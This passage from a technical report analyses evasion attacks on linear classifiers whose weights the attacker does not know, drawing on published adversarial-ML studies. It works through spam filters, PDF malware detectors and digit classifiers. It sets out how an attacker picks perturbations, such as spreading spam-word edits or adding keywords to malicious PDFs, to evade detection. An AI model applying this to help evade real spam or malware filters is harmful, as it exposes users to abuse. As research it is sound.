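m·δ + z·√(δᵀΣδ) ≤ −r, with z = Φ⁻¹(α).

If α is at least one half, z is not negative, and the left side is a linear function plus a non-negative multiple of a norm. Both are convex, so a perturbation halfway between two that satisfy the condition also satisfies it. Minimising ‖δ‖ under this condition is a second-order cone program, a convex problem in which linear expressions bound the lengths of vectors, and standard solvers find its global minimum. The attacker can add limits on pixel values or a rule that features may only increase, because these are linear inequalities. Requiring word counts to be whole numbers would make the problem non-convex, since the average of two permitted counts may not be a whole number.

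For α below one half, z is negative and the problem is no longer convex. An attacker who expects to fail gains from uncertainty, so they may prefer a direction in which the weights are poorly known.

Under the ℓ₂ norm, setting the derivatives of the constrained problem to zero gives

δ = −c·(I + κΣ)⁻¹m

for some positive c and some κ ≥ 0, both of which depend on α. At α = 50%, κ is zero and the attacker moves straight against m. As α approaches the ceiling, κ grows and the direction turns towards −Σ⁻¹m. If the errors in the weights are independent, the formula divides the change in each feature by 1 + κ times the variance of its weight, so the attack relies less on the weights that the attacker knows least about.

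The saving can be large. Suppose two features each have a mean weight of 1, but the standard deviation is 0.1 for the first weight and 1 for the second. The required drop is again 1.

| Direction of the perturbation | Length for 95% | Length for 99% | Ceiling in this direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight against m | 4.08 | out of reach | 97.7% |
| −Σ⁻¹m | 1.18 | 1.29 | over 99.99% |
| best for the chosen α | 1.15 | 1.27 | over 99.99% |

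The best perturbation for a 95% success rate changes the second feature only about 7% as much as the first. A perturbation directly opposite to m changes both features equally, so most of its extra length is needed to outweigh the uncertainty about the second weight.

The projection in Gubri's unregularised spam filter has this weakness because of the weight of "cs". The earlier rough figures were 15.8 for the drop in the expected score per unit of λ and 8.8 for the added standard deviation, so the success probability along that line can't exceed Φ(15.8/8.8), or about 96%. This would explain why Gubri found that the intensity "explodes" as α approaches 1. A direction that leaves out "cs" may still reach a success rate of 99%.

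Uncertainty also changes the best attack under the ℓ₁ norm. An attacker who knows the weights can use the whole budget on one feature. Suppose instead that four weights each have a mean of 1 and an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the score must drop by 1, and the ℓ₁ budget is 2. Changing one feature by 2 succeeds with probability Φ(1/2), or 69%. Changing all four by 0.5 gives the same expected drop but halves its standard deviation, so the attack succeeds with probability Φ(1), or 84%. A spammer who is unsure of the weights should therefore spread the edits over several words.

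### When the original score is uncertain too

In the threat model here, the attacker gets no feedback and doesn't know r. Let m, Σ and x include the intercept again, as in the derivation of Gubri's quadratic. The condition becomes

m·(x + δ) + z·√((x + δ)ᵀΣ(x + δ)) ≤ 0,

which is still a second-order cone constraint. The success probability now depends only on where the altered input ends up.

In this version, the highest success rate can occur at a finite distance. In the earlier one-feature example, with weight 2 and intercept −1, the success probability peaks at x = −0.32, where the expected score is 6.4 standard deviations below zero. It then declines towards Φ(4), or 99.997%, which is why two different intensities gave exactly 99.999%. If α is above the highest success probability along the chosen line, no intensity reaches it. The quadratic may still have roots, but they lie below 1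 and give a success probability of 1 − α.

### A prior with mean zero

If m = 0, the success probability for a known drop r is Φ(−r/√(δᵀΣδ)), which is below 50% for every perturbation and approaches 50% as the perturbation gets longer. With Σ equal to the identity and r = 1, the probability is 16% for a budget of 1 and 46% for a budget of 10.

Logistic regression with C = 1 can give the word "prize" a positive or a negative weight, depending on the training data. Swapping the two labels throughout any training set turns the learned w into −w. If an attacker who knows only the specification considers both versions of each training set equally plausible, the prior over w is symmetric around zero, and the specification provides no useful direction for the perturbation.

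The attacker has to get the direction from labelled examples or from general knowledge, such as that spam often promises prizes. Even learning that the filter blocks a particular email would help, because positive weights would become more likely for the words in that email and the mean would no longer be zero.

A careless choice of prior can hide how little the attacker knows. Suppose that 100 features have no relation to the label, so the surrogate's weights are only noise. An attacker who uses w_A as the mean and V_A as the covariance will calculate mᵀΣ⁻¹m to be about 100 and the maximum success rate to be Φ(10), or almost 100%, but the real success rate is below 50%. The prior centred on zero from the previous section largely avoids this error.

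### A finite list of possible classifiers

The prior may instead be a collection of weight vectors, each with its own probability, obtained for example from the bootstrap. The attacker then wants to fool a set of classifiers whose total probability is as large as possible.

Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, study this problem for a defender who picks a classifier at random from a list the attacker knows exactly. For a single perturbation, the calculation is the same if the defender uses one fixed classifier and the attacker has a prior over which one on the list it is.

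The decision boundaries of n linear classifiers divide the input space into regions. Each classifier gives the same label throughout a region, so the success probability is constant there too. With two labels, there are at most 2ⁿ regions, one for each subset of classifiers that could be fooled. Each region is convex because it is an intersection of half-spaces.

The attacker can therefore find the best perturbation exactly. For each region, the attacker finds the point nearest to x by minimising a quadratic function under linear constraints. The attacker discards regions whose nearest point is beyond the budget, then chooses the remaining region with the highest success probability. If the number of classifiers is constant, the running time is polynomial in the number of features. Five classifiers give at most 32 regions, but 20 give up to about a million, and a bootstrap can easily produce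 1,000 classifiers.

Having few features also limits the number of regions. In three dimensions, 1,000 planes create at most about 167 million regions, far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The problem becomes difficult when there are many classifiers and many features.

### Why the exact problem is hard

Perdomo and Singer prove that a version of the problem is NP-complete, so an efficient method for it would also efficiently solve a large family of other problems for which no such method is known. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of a given set of numbers pᵢ add up to a target B. They construct one classifier per feature, give classifier i the probability pᵢ, and place x where a tiny change can make any chosen subset of the classifiers misclassify it. Finding a perturbation that succeeds with probability exactly B then means finding a subset of the pᵢ that adds up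 to B.

An attacker, however, wants a success probability of at least α. In the construction, this is trivial, because a small change to every feature fools all the classifiers at once. But Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2025) show in *Lattice Climber Attack* that, for equally likely linear classifiers and any ℓp norm with p above 1, it is NP-hard for some budgets to decide whether any perturbation has a success probability of at least a given value.

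A shorter argument comes from Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*. Take equally likely classifiers without intercepts, with weights w₁, …, wₙ, and a positive input at the origin. The attacker looks for a δ that makes wₖ·δ negative for as many k as possible. Now regard each wₖ as a data point and δ as the weights of a linear classifier. The attacker's task is to find the linear classifier with the fewest errors on these points, which is a known NP-hard problem. The budget makes no difference, since shortening δ doesn't change any signs. (The paper counts a score of exactly zero as an error, which would let δ = 0 fool everything, so the argument needs strict inequalities.)

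The easy case is checking whether one perturbation can fool every classifier on the list. Under the reversal, this is like checking whether a boundary can separate two classes perfectly, which convex optimisation can do efficiently.

### Why the normal prior is easier

A normal prior leads to a simpler problem than a list of 1,000 classifiers, even though it covers infinitely many. Under the normal prior, the success probability depends on δ only through the mean and variance of the drop, and when α is at least one half, the successful perturbations form one convex set. With a finite list, they can form several separate regions.

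Suppose three equally likely weight vectors have length 1 and point 120° apart. Fooling each classifier requires lowering its score by at least 0.5, and the ℓ₂ budget is 1. Moving one unit along any of the vectors raises that classifier's score by 1 and lowers the other two by 0.5, so the attack succeeds with probability 2/3. There are three such perturbations, one along each vector. Their average is zero, which fools none of the classifiers, and the midpoint between any two fools only one. A search that improves δ gradually could have to pass through worse perturbations to reach a better one.

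The mean of these three vectors is zero, but the attack still succeeds with probability 67%. Under a normal prior with the same mean and covariance, the same perturbation would succeed with probability only 24%. So the ceiling Φ(√(mᵀΣ⁻¹m)) applies to normal priors and can be wrong for a finite list. The 50% limit for a mean of zero holds for every prior that is symmetric around zero, but these three vectors are not symmetric.

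If a large collection of weight vectors looks roughly normal, the attacker can avoid the hard problem by computing the collection's mean and covariance and solving the convex problem instead. The attacker then counts how many of the corresponding classifiers the perturbation fools. This count doesn't rely on the normal approximation, so it will show whether the approximation is badly wrong.

### Attacking the average can fail

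Attacking a single classifier with the averaged weight vector is simpler, but Perdomo and Singer explain that it can fail. A few classifiers with very negative scores can pull the average score below zero while most of the others still label the input correctly.

An attacker with an ℓ₂ budget of 1.1 might face three equally likely classifiers with weights (10, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1), each giving the original input a score of 1. The average weight vector points mostly along the first feature. Moving the input against it by the whole budget gives scores of −9.8, 0.78 and 0.78. The average score is well below zero, but only the first classifier misclassifies the input. The perturbation (−0.2, −1.05) is slightly shorter and makes all three misclassify it. Rescaling every classifier to the same length before averaging doesn't help here, since the second and third scores would still be positive,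 at 0.016.

Perdomo and Singer replace the number of classifiers still to be fooled with a convex function of the perturbation,

f(δ) = Σᵢ pᵢ · max(0, y(wᵢ·(x + δ) + bᵢ)).

Perdomo and Singer call the individual terms reverse hinge losses. Each term is positive while its classifier is right and zero once it is wrong, so a classifier that is already wrong no longer influences the search. Support vector machine training similarly replaces the number of errors with a convex loss. To minimise f, Perdomo and Singer use projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts δ to reduce f and moves it back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it.

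If some perturbation within the budget fools every classifier, the minimum of f is zero and the relaxation has the same optimum as the original problem. The algorithm can get as close to this minimum as the attacker wants, in a number of steps that depends on the budget and the required precision. If f is close to zero but not exactly zero, some scores may still be slightly positive. The attacker can prevent this by aiming for scores a little below zero.

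Without such a common solution, the relaxation can fail completely. Meunier and colleagues give an example with one feature and two classifiers, f₁(x) = −x − ½ and f₂(x) = x − ½. Both classifiers correctly label the input 0 as negative. An attacker with a budget of 1 can move it to −1 and fool the first classifier, or to 1 and fool the second, for a success probability of 50%. But the relaxed function equals 0.5 at the starting point and 0.75 at either of these positions. Its slope at the start is zero, so gradient descent doesn't move.

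Gnecco Heredia and colleagues aim for a weaker guarantee in such cases. Their attack keeps a pool of classifiers it can fool together and tries to add the others one at a time. Each time, it minimises the reverse hinge loss over the enlarged pool, and it discards the new classifier if it can't fool them all. Under mild assumptions, the final perturbation is maximal, meaning that no other classifier can be added to the set it fools. The attack needs only one convex search per classifier.

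A maximal perturbation isn't always the best one. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an example with four classifiers in which the attacker can fool 1, 2 and 3 together, or 1 and 4, or 3 and 4. If the four are equally likely, an attack that starts with classifier 4 can add only 1 or 3 and stops at 50%, while fooling 1, 2 and 3 reaches 75%. With two classifiers, trying the more likely one first is optimal.

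ARC, an older method from *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, also attacks classifiers one by one, but guarantees only that it will fool at least one classifier if that is possible. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues compared ARC with gradient ascent on the average loss, using two linear classifiers and varying the angle between their weight vectors from 0° to 180°. Each method did better at some angles, because ARC can miss a small region where both classifiers fail, and gradient ascent can move in a direction where neither fails.

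### When to choose the perturbation at random

An attacker who trusts the prior gains nothing by randomising. The success probability of a random choice is an average of the perturbations' success probabilities, so it can't exceed the highest of them. Meunier and colleagues make the same point about a defender who randomises with known probabilities.

Randomising helps if the attacker wants a guaranteed success rate whichever classifier on the list is the real one. In the example with one feature, any fixed perturbation fails against at least one of the two classifiers, but tossing a coin between moving to −1 and moving to 1 succeeds half the time against either. With the three vectors at 120°, choosing one of the three good perturbations at random succeeds against each classifier with probability 2/3. The attacker doesn't need to know how probable each classifier is, which is useful when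 the list is reliable but the prior over it is a guess.

Perdomo and Singer treat this as a zero-sum game between the attacker and a defender who chooses the classifier. Their algorithm, multiplicative weights, starts with equal probabilities for all classifiers and finds the best single perturbation. It then lowers the probabilities of the classifiers that this perturbation fooled and repeats the search, so later rounds concentrate on the classifiers that earlier perturbations failed to fool. The final attack picks at random from the perturbations found in all rounds. For n classifiers, 4·ln(n)/t² rounds are enough to come within a tolerance t of the best possible guarantee. For five classifiers and a tolerance of ten percentage points, that is 644 rounds, but Perdomo and Singer ran only 30 in their experiments.

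### Five classifiers of handwritten digits

Perdomo and Singer tested these attacks on images of handwritten digits. They trained five linear support vector machines to distinguish 0 from 1 and another five to distinguish 0, 1 and 2. To make the classifiers differ, they set a random 75% of the pixels to zero in each one's training data. All ten had test accuracy above 97%. For each task, they attacked 100 images that all five classifiers had labelled correctly, with ℓ₂ budgets of 2.3 for two digits and 1.3 for three.

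The table converts the reported accuracies into success rates. "Average" is the success rate against a classifier chosen at random. "Worst case" is the success rate against the most resistant classifier for each image, averaged over the images.

| Attack | Two digits, average | Two digits, worst case | Three digits, average | Three digits, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best attack on one classifier | 20% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
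| Attack on the averaged classifier | 66.2% | 35% | 68.6% | 45% |
| Best single perturbation, exact method | 87.2% | 66% | 88% | 70% |
| Randomised, convex relaxation | 70.3% | 58% | 65.4% | 48% |
| Randomised, exact method | 86.4% | 85% | 86.6% | 83.2% |

An attack computed on one classifier had an average success rate of 20%, the rate it would have if it fooled only that one of the five classifiers. Randomising with the exact method raised the worst-case success rate by 19 points for two digits and 13 for three, and lowered the average by about one point.

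The convex relaxation did much worse than the exact method and, for three digits, had a lower average success rate than the simple attack on the averaged classifier. Perdomo and Singer deliberately chose budgets too small to fool every classifier on every image, so the relaxation's guarantee often didn't apply. Its randomised version is also designed for the worst case rather than the average. In the worst case, it did slightly better than the averaged attack on three digits and clearly better on two.

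The choice of method also affected how much the images had to change. On three digits, to match the worst-case success rate that the randomised exact attack reached at a budget of 1.3, the best single perturbation needed a budget of 1.57 and the attack on the averaged classifier needed 2.1. The attack on one classifier had a worst-case success rate of no more than 1% even at a budget of 40.

These differences are probably larger than an attacker would face in this threat model. Perdomo and Singer trained the five classifiers in a way that made them rely on mostly different pixels, whereas classifiers with the same specification and data source use the same features and, with enough data, have similar weights. The attacker also knew all five classifiers exactly, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the attack works on a classifier outside this set.

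## Can an attacker ever be certain of success without the weights?

Under a normal prior, the success probability never reaches 100%. An attacker who wants certainty can replace the prior with a set W of weight vectors that the target might have. The attacker then needs a single perturbation that evades the classifier for every weight vector in W.

### A criterion for certainty

Suppose again that the target's score has to fall by a known amount r. The perturbation δ must then satisfy w·δ ≤ −r for every w in W. The answer depends on the convex hull of W, which contains all weighted averages of its members. The hull of two vectors is the line segment between them, and the hull of three is usually a filled triangle. Let h be the smallest dual norm of any vector in the hull, and assume that W is closed and bounded. A perturbation of size at most ε that works against all of W exists exactly when

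ε·h ≥ r.

For one half of the proof, if δ lowers the score by at least r under every w in W, it also does so under every average u of these weight vectors. The dual-norm inequality then gives r ≤ −u·δ ≤ ε‖u‖_* for every such u, including the one with the smallest dual norm.

For the other half, take the ℓ₂ norm and let u be the point of the hull nearest to zero. The segment from u to any w in W stays inside the hull, so moving from u towards w can't bring the point closer to zero. Therefore w·u ≥ ‖u‖₂², and the perturbation δ = −ε·u/‖u‖₂ lowers the score by at least ε‖u‖₂ under every w. For other norms, the minimax theorem of game theory gives the same result.

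If the hull contains zero, no budget is large enough to guarantee success. Some weighted average of the possible weight vectors is then zero, so the changes in score that δ causes also average to zero and can't all be negative. The table shows four sets in two dimensions, with r = 3.

| Possible weight vectors | Point of the hull nearest to zero | Smallest ℓ₂ budget | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
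| (2, 1) and (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | 1.41 | (−1, −1) |
| (2, 1) and (−1, 2) | (0.5, 1.5) | 1.90 | (−0.6, −1.8) |
| (2, 1) and (−2, −0.5) | (−0.08, 0.22) | 12.8 | (4.5, −12) |
| (2, 1), (−2, 1) and (0, −1) | (0, 0) | none | none |

An attacker who knew that the weights were (2, 1) would need a budget of 1.34, so certainty requires a budget only 5% larger in the first row. In the third row, the two vectors are nearly opposite, and certainty requires a budget almost ten times as large. In the last row, a quarter of the first vector plus a quarter of the second plus half of the third is zero, although no two of the vectors are opposite.

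The extra perturbation needed for certainty also depends on the norm. In the first row, (−1, −1) is a smallest perturbation that guarantees success under all three norms. Under ℓ₁, it is a third larger than an attacker with perfect knowledge would need, because that attacker would change only the feature with the larger weight. Under ℓ∞, it is no larger, because the best direction depends only on the signs of the weights, which agree here.

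If the original score is uncertain too, each possible classifier i gives the input its own score sᵢ. The same minimax argument shows that one perturbation fools them all exactly when

Σᵢ pᵢsᵢ ≤ ε·‖Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ‖_*

for every choice of probabilities pᵢ. In other words, the budget must be large enough to fool every weighted average of the classifiers, including averages that aren't on the list. Randomising, which Perdomo and Singer use when no single perturbation fools every classifier, can't produce certainty. A random choice is certain to succeed only if every perturbation it might select is.

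### Choosing the set of possible weights

A normal prior gives some probability to every region of the weight space, so its W is the whole space and its hull contains zero. The attacker could cut off the tails and keep only the ellipsoid around the mean m that holds 95% of the probability,

(w − m)ᵀΣ⁻¹(w − m) ≤ c².

The worst weight vector in the ellipsoid changes the score by m·δ + c·√(δᵀΣδ), where c is 2.45 for two weights and 11.2 for 100 weights. The attacker needs this change to be at most −r. This is the previous section's condition for a chosen success probability, with c in place of z. With two weights, a perturbation that works for the whole ellipsoid succeeds with probability at least 99.3%, because it also works for many weight vectors outside the ellipsoid. With 100 weights, the attacker would have to allow for 11.2 standard deviations, although 1.645 would be enough for a 95%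 success rate.

If the attacker knows only a range for each weight, the possible weight vector nearest to zero takes the value closest to zero from each range. Suppose the weight of "prize" is between 2 and 3, "free" between −0.5 and 1.5, and "meeting" between −2 and −1. The nearest vector is then (2, 0, −1), so the spammer should remove "prize", add "meeting" and leave "free" unchanged. If the features can vary continuously, the shortest perturbation certain to lower the score by at least 3 is (−1.2, 0, 0.6).

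The specification alone gives no such ranges. Because of the label swap described earlier, W contains −w whenever it contains w, so its hull contains zero. To be certain of success, the attacker needs information about how the target labels some inputs.

### Classifiers that separate a known data set

Suppose the attacker has a set S of labelled examples and knows that the target labels all of them correctly. W, the set of weights the target might have, then contains the weights of every linear classifier that separates the two classes in S. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, proved that one direction works against all of these classifiers. That direction is the weight vector w* of the maximum-margin classifier, the one whose boundary lies farthest from the nearest example.

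Their proof starts from a standard fact about support vector machines: w* = Σᵢ aᵢyᵢxᵢ, for some numbers aᵢ ≥ 0 with Σᵢ aᵢyᵢ = 0. Take any other separating classifier, with weights w and intercept b, and let γ be the smallest absolute score that it gives to an example in S. Because Σᵢ aᵢyᵢb = 0, the intercept can be added for free:

w·w* = Σᵢ aᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ γ·Σᵢ aᵢ > 0.

Moving a positive input against w* therefore lowers its score under every separating classifier, and a long enough step changes the label. For a negative input, the attacker moves along w* instead. If the input's score has absolute value s, the perturbation −c·y·w* changes the label for every c above s/(γ·Σᵢ aᵢ).

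This formula is easier to read as a distance. Scale all weight vectors to length 1, so that s and γ are distances from the boundary. Then Σᵢ aᵢ = 1/γ*, where γ* is the margin of the maximum-margin classifier, and any step longer than

γ*·s/γ

is enough. The direction comes from S alone, but the step length also depends on s/γ, which the attacker doesn't know.

### Does one step length work for every example?

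For the example nearest to the classifier's boundary, s equals γ, and a step just over γ* is enough. So for every separating classifier, a step of that length changes the label of at least one example in S. Charles and colleagues also remark that one "universal constant" works for every separating classifier and every example in S. This remark is still in the version they published in 2019, but a set of three examples shows that it is wrong.

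Let (1, 0) and (1, 10) be positive and (−1, 0) negative. The maximum-margin boundary is the vertical line halfway between the classes, so w* = (1, 0) and γ* = 1. A classifier with weights (η, 1) and no intercept gives the three examples scores of η, 10 + η and −η, so it separates them for any positive η, however small. Moving (1, 10) a distance c to the left changes its score to 10 + η − cη. This is negative only if

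c > 1 + 10/η.

The attacker needs a step longer than 101 when η = 0.1 and longer than 1,001 when η = 0.01. The required length grows without limit as η approaches zero, so no fixed step length works for every separating classifier. The error is inferring a claim about every example from a claim about some example. The bound is correct, and it is exact here because s/γ = (10 + η)/η.

The remark becomes true if the attacker can rule out classifiers whose largest score on S is more than K times their smallest, because a step just over K·γ* then always works. It also becomes true if the attacker uses a different direction. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the average positive and negative examples in S. For any separating classifier, w·(μ₊ − μ₋) is the average score of the positive examples plus the average absolute score of the negative ones. If there are n₊ positive examples and one of them has score s, the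 first average is at least s/n₊. The perturbation −n₊(μ₊ − μ₋) therefore makes every separating classifier misclassify every positive example.

In the example, μ₊ − μ₋ = (2, 5), so this perturbation is (−4, −10). It moves (1, 10) to (−3, 0), which scores −3η. The guarantee has little practical value for a large data set, because with 1,000 spam emails the spammer would have to move an email by 1,000 times the distance between the class averages.

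A spammer can also be certain of success by replacing the spam with one of the legitimate emails in S, since every separating classifier labels those correctly. This solution is trivial, because the delivered email would no longer be spam.

### Classifiers trained on separate samples

An attacker in this threat model can't know that the target labels a whole data set correctly. Charles and colleagues therefore also consider two linear classifiers trained on independent samples of n examples from the same source, like the surrogate and the target. They leave out the intercepts for simplicity and make these assumptions:

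- no input is longer than R, and no weight vector is longer than B;
- whether one classifier labels an example correctly is independent of the other classifier's training;
- each classifier gives at least a fraction 1 − ρ of its own training examples a score of 1 or more on the correct side.

Then, with probability at least 1 − 4/n², the two samples together contain a subset S whose maximum-margin direction works against both classifiers on every example in S. From each sample, S includes at least

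(1 − 2ρ)n − 2BR√n − 4√(n·ln n)

examples. The proof uses a bound on how much worse a classifier can do on new examples than on its own training data. It follows that each classifier labels most of the other's sample correctly. S contains the examples that both label correctly, so both classifiers separate S and the earlier theorem applies.

With n = 10,000, ρ = 0.1 and BR = 5, S includes at least 5,786 examples from each sample, and the chance of an exception is at most four in 100 million. With 500 examples, the formula gives a negative number, so the theorem guarantees nothing. If BR is 50, the theorem guarantees nothing for samples smaller than about 20,000 examples.

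The theorem doesn't help this attacker find the direction. To construct S, the attacker would need to have the defender's training set and know which examples the target labels correctly. The theorem also gives no step length.

Showing that two linear classifiers have a shared direction is a weak result. By the convex-hull criterion, any two weight vectors have one unless they point in exactly opposite directions, because otherwise the segment between them misses zero. If both vectors have length 1, moving against their sum lowers both scores, because the sum's dot product with either vector is 1 plus the cosine of the angle between them. The theorem is stronger because it shows that a shared direction can be the maximum-margin direction for a large part of the data.

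An attacker could instead compute the maximum-margin direction from its own sample, after removing the examples that the surrogate gets wrong. This direction is certain to work if the target labels all the remaining examples correctly, but the attacker can't check that without querying the target.

### Moving along the difference between the class means

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, study a direction that requires no surrogate. Let

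d = ½(μ₊ − μ₋),

where μ₊ and μ₋ are now the means of the two classes in the source of the data. The attacker moves positive inputs along −d and negative inputs along +d. Fresh labelled examples are enough to estimate d, and the attacker doesn't have to guess the defender's regularisation or fitting method.

Against a linear classifier, a long enough step works exactly when w·d > 0, that is, when positive inputs have a higher average score than negative ones. If the classes are equally common, w·d equals the average absolute score minus twice the part from mislabelled inputs, so the step works exactly when mislabelled inputs account for less than half of the total absolute score.

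A classifier that makes no errors always meets this condition, but a very accurate one can fail it. Suppose a classifier labels inputs by the sign of a single feature, and all negative inputs are at −1. If 99% of the positive inputs are at 1 and the other 1% are at −300, the classifier is 99.5% accurate. But the positive mean is −2.01, which is below the negative mean of −1, so d points the wrong way. Tramèr and colleagues found that, on images of handwritten 3s and 7s, every linear classifier that failed the condition had low accuracy.

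An input with absolute score s needs a step of s/(w·d) times d. If the classifier makes no errors and the classes are equally common, the average of s is w·d, so the average step length is ‖d‖, half the distance between the class means, whatever the weights are. By Markov's inequality, a step k times this average length fails on at most 1/k of all inputs.

This guarantee holds against every error-free linear classifier, but it covers only the share of inputs that are fooled, so the attacker can't be certain about any particular email. To be sure of fooling at least 90% of inputs, the attacker would also have to move each one by five times the distance between the class means.

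For classifiers with errors, Tramèr and colleagues bound the average step by

‖d‖ + 4LM/Δ,

where L is the error rate, M is the length of the longest input, and Δ is the cosine of the angle between w and d. They adapted this from a result by Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, about the shortest ℓ₂ attack, which requires the weights. For equally common classes and no intercept, the average distance to the boundary is at most ‖d‖ + 2ML. So if the class means are close together, every accurate linear classifier is easy to fool.

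Fawzi and colleagues illustrate this with small images that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line. The background is slightly brighter in the vertical class, and a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly only by using this difference. With 25 pixels and background values of 0.02 and −0.02, ‖d‖ is 0.1. This is also the average distance from the images to the decision boundary of the most robust error-free linear classifier. Changing every pixel by slightly more than 0.02 fools that classifier on every image.

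The bound is less informative when the classifier makes errors. For a linear support vector machine that distinguished 4s from 5s, Fawzi and colleagues measured an average distance of 0.08 on images of length 1. With a training error of 4.8%, the term 2ML alone is 0.096, so the bound would exceed the measured distance even if the class means were identical.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the class-mean direction on the 3s and 7s with a fixed ℓ₂ step of 4. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39%, although people could still easily read the digits. Δ was 0.55, so fooling the classifier in this direction takes a step about 1.8 times (1/0.55) as long as the shortest attack. In a second test, on Android apps described by 1,000 yes-or-no features, they rounded the shifted values back to yes or no. Changing fewer than ten features per app on average reduced a linear classifier's accuracy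 from above 94% to 65%.

An attacker who estimates d from n examples per class gets a noisy estimate. For inputs of length 1, the error has a typical length of at most 1/√(2n), or about 0.07 with 100 examples per class and 0.007 with 10,000. Its effect on the attack depends on its size relative to ‖d‖. When the class means are close together, accurate classifiers are easy to fool, but the attacker also needs more data to estimate the direction of d well.

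## How much does limited knowledge cost the attacker in experiments?

An experimenter can measure how much knowing the weights helps an attacker by attacking the same target twice with the same budget, first using the target's own weights and then a surrogate's. Between 2013 and 2019, researchers ran such comparisons on linear classifiers of PDF files, handwritten digits and Android apps. The gap between the two success rates ranged from a few percentage points to almost 90, depending mainly on the budget and on how strongly the classifiers were regularised.

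### PDF malware with 100 surrogate files

In their 2013 experiments, Biggio and colleagues attacked linear support vector machines that detect malicious PDF files from the counts of about 100 keywords. They took 500 malicious and 500 legitimate files and trained each target classifier on a random half. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords to a malicious file but could not remove any. The attacker trained the surrogate classifier on 100 files, a fifth as many as the defender used.

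With perfect knowledge, the attacker nearly always evaded the linear classifier by adding five to ten keywords, whatever the value of C. With limited knowledge, the success rate was only slightly lower, though the paper gives no exact figures. One likely reason is that the attack needs very little information. It keeps adding the keyword that the classifier treats as the strongest evidence of a legitimate file, usually "/Linearized", until the count reaches a cap of 100. A surrogate with inaccurate weights is good enough if it ranks the right keyword first.

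The attacker in this experiment labelled its 100 files by querying the target, which the threat model here forbids. That made little difference, because the targets labelled almost all of these files correctly and the true labels gave similar results. The surrogates also used C = 100 whatever the target used, so the attack did not depend on an exact copy of the specification. The setup may have favoured the attacker, because the surrogate's files came from the test set, which also supplied the files to be disguised.

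Biggio and colleagues also tried to make the attack more reliable by moving the altered files towards regions where legitimate files are common. Against a linear classifier, this lowered the success rate under both perfect and limited knowledge, because the attacker used some of the allowed changes in ways that had little effect on the score. Their experiment on handwritten digits, where a linear classifier had to tell 3s from 7s, assumed perfect knowledge, so it doesn't measure the effect of limited knowledge.

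### The angle between two gradients

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, give a formula for how much of an attack's effect survives the move from surrogate to target. Let g_D be the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the input, and g_A the gradient of the surrogate's. Under the ℓ₂ norm, the attacker spends the whole budget ε along the surrogate's gradient, so δ = ε·g_A/‖g_A‖. To a first approximation, the target's loss then rises by

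g_D·δ = ε · ‖g_D‖ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with perfect knowledge has θ = 0 and raises the loss by ε‖g_D‖. The cosine, which Demontis and colleagues call the gradient alignment, is the fraction of that damage which the attacker keeps when working from a surrogate.

For a linear classifier the formula is exact. The loss in these experiments is the score multiplied by −y, so its gradient is −y·w, and θ is the angle between w_A and w_D for every input. To change an input's label, the attacker needs a perturbation equal in size to the perfect-knowledge minimum from the earlier section divided by cos θ. An alignment (cos θ) of 0.5 doubles the necessary perturbation, and an alignment of 0.1 multiplies it by ten.

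Demontis and colleagues use the other factor, ‖g_D‖, as a measure of the target's vulnerability. But for a linear classifier it equals ‖w_D‖, which rescaling can change without moving the boundary. They accept the measure only for comparisons within one learning algorithm. In their tests, a weakly regularised logistic regression had the largest gradients of all the classifiers but was not the easiest to fool.

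Under the ℓ₁ norm, the attacker changes the feature with the largest weight in the surrogate. If the target's weight on that feature has the same sign, the fraction of the damage that carries over to the target is that weight divided by the target's largest weight. Two weight vectors can be far from parallel and still have the same most important feature, which is consistent with the small gap for PDF files.

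### Handwritten 8s and 9s

Demontis and colleagues measured the alignment and the success of the attack on images of the digits 8 and 9, with 784 pixels scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They trained the target and the surrogate on separate sets of 5,900 images each, and the attacker sent no queries. They averaged the results over ten random splits. The experiment included three linear methods: the support vector machine, logistic regression and the ridge classifier, which fits the labels by penalised least squares. They trained a weakly and a strongly regularised version of each. Regularisation gets stronger as C falls for the first two methods and as α rises for the ridge classifier.

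The paper describes an attacker who does not know the type of classifier, but it reports results for every combination of surrogate and target. In the combinations below, the target is linear and the surrogate has the same specification, as in this report's threat model. The percentages are the target's error rates on altered images. Before the attack, its error rate was 2% or 3%.

| Target and surrogate | Alignment | Perfect knowledge, ε = 1 | Limited knowledge, ε = 1 | Perfect knowledge, ε = 2 | Limited knowledge, ε = 2 | Limited knowledge, ε = 5 |
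|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, C = 100 | 0.14 | 96% | 9% | 100% | 27% | 83% |
| Support vector machine, C = 0.01 | 0.88 | 19% | 14% | 79% | 70% | 100% |
| Logistic regression, C = 10 | 0.25 | 89% | 11% | 100% | 40% | 97% |
| Logistic regression, C = 1 | 0.51 | 60% | 15% | 98% | 64% | 100% |
| Ridge classifier, α = 1 | 0.18 | 100% | 11% | 100% | 46% | 98% |
| Ridge classifier, α = 10 | 0.47 | 83% | 15% | 100% | 81% | 100% |

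With perfect knowledge, a budget of 5 fooled every one of these classifiers on every image, to the nearest percentage point.

The alignments are low for classifiers that share a specification and a data source. At C = 100, the weight vectors of two support vector machines are 82° apart, because each contains errors that are independent of the other's. At C = 0.01, the angle is 28°. When the two samples are equally large, the alignment is also roughly the fraction of the surrogate's drop in score that carries over to the target. This fraction was calculated only from theory in an earlier section.

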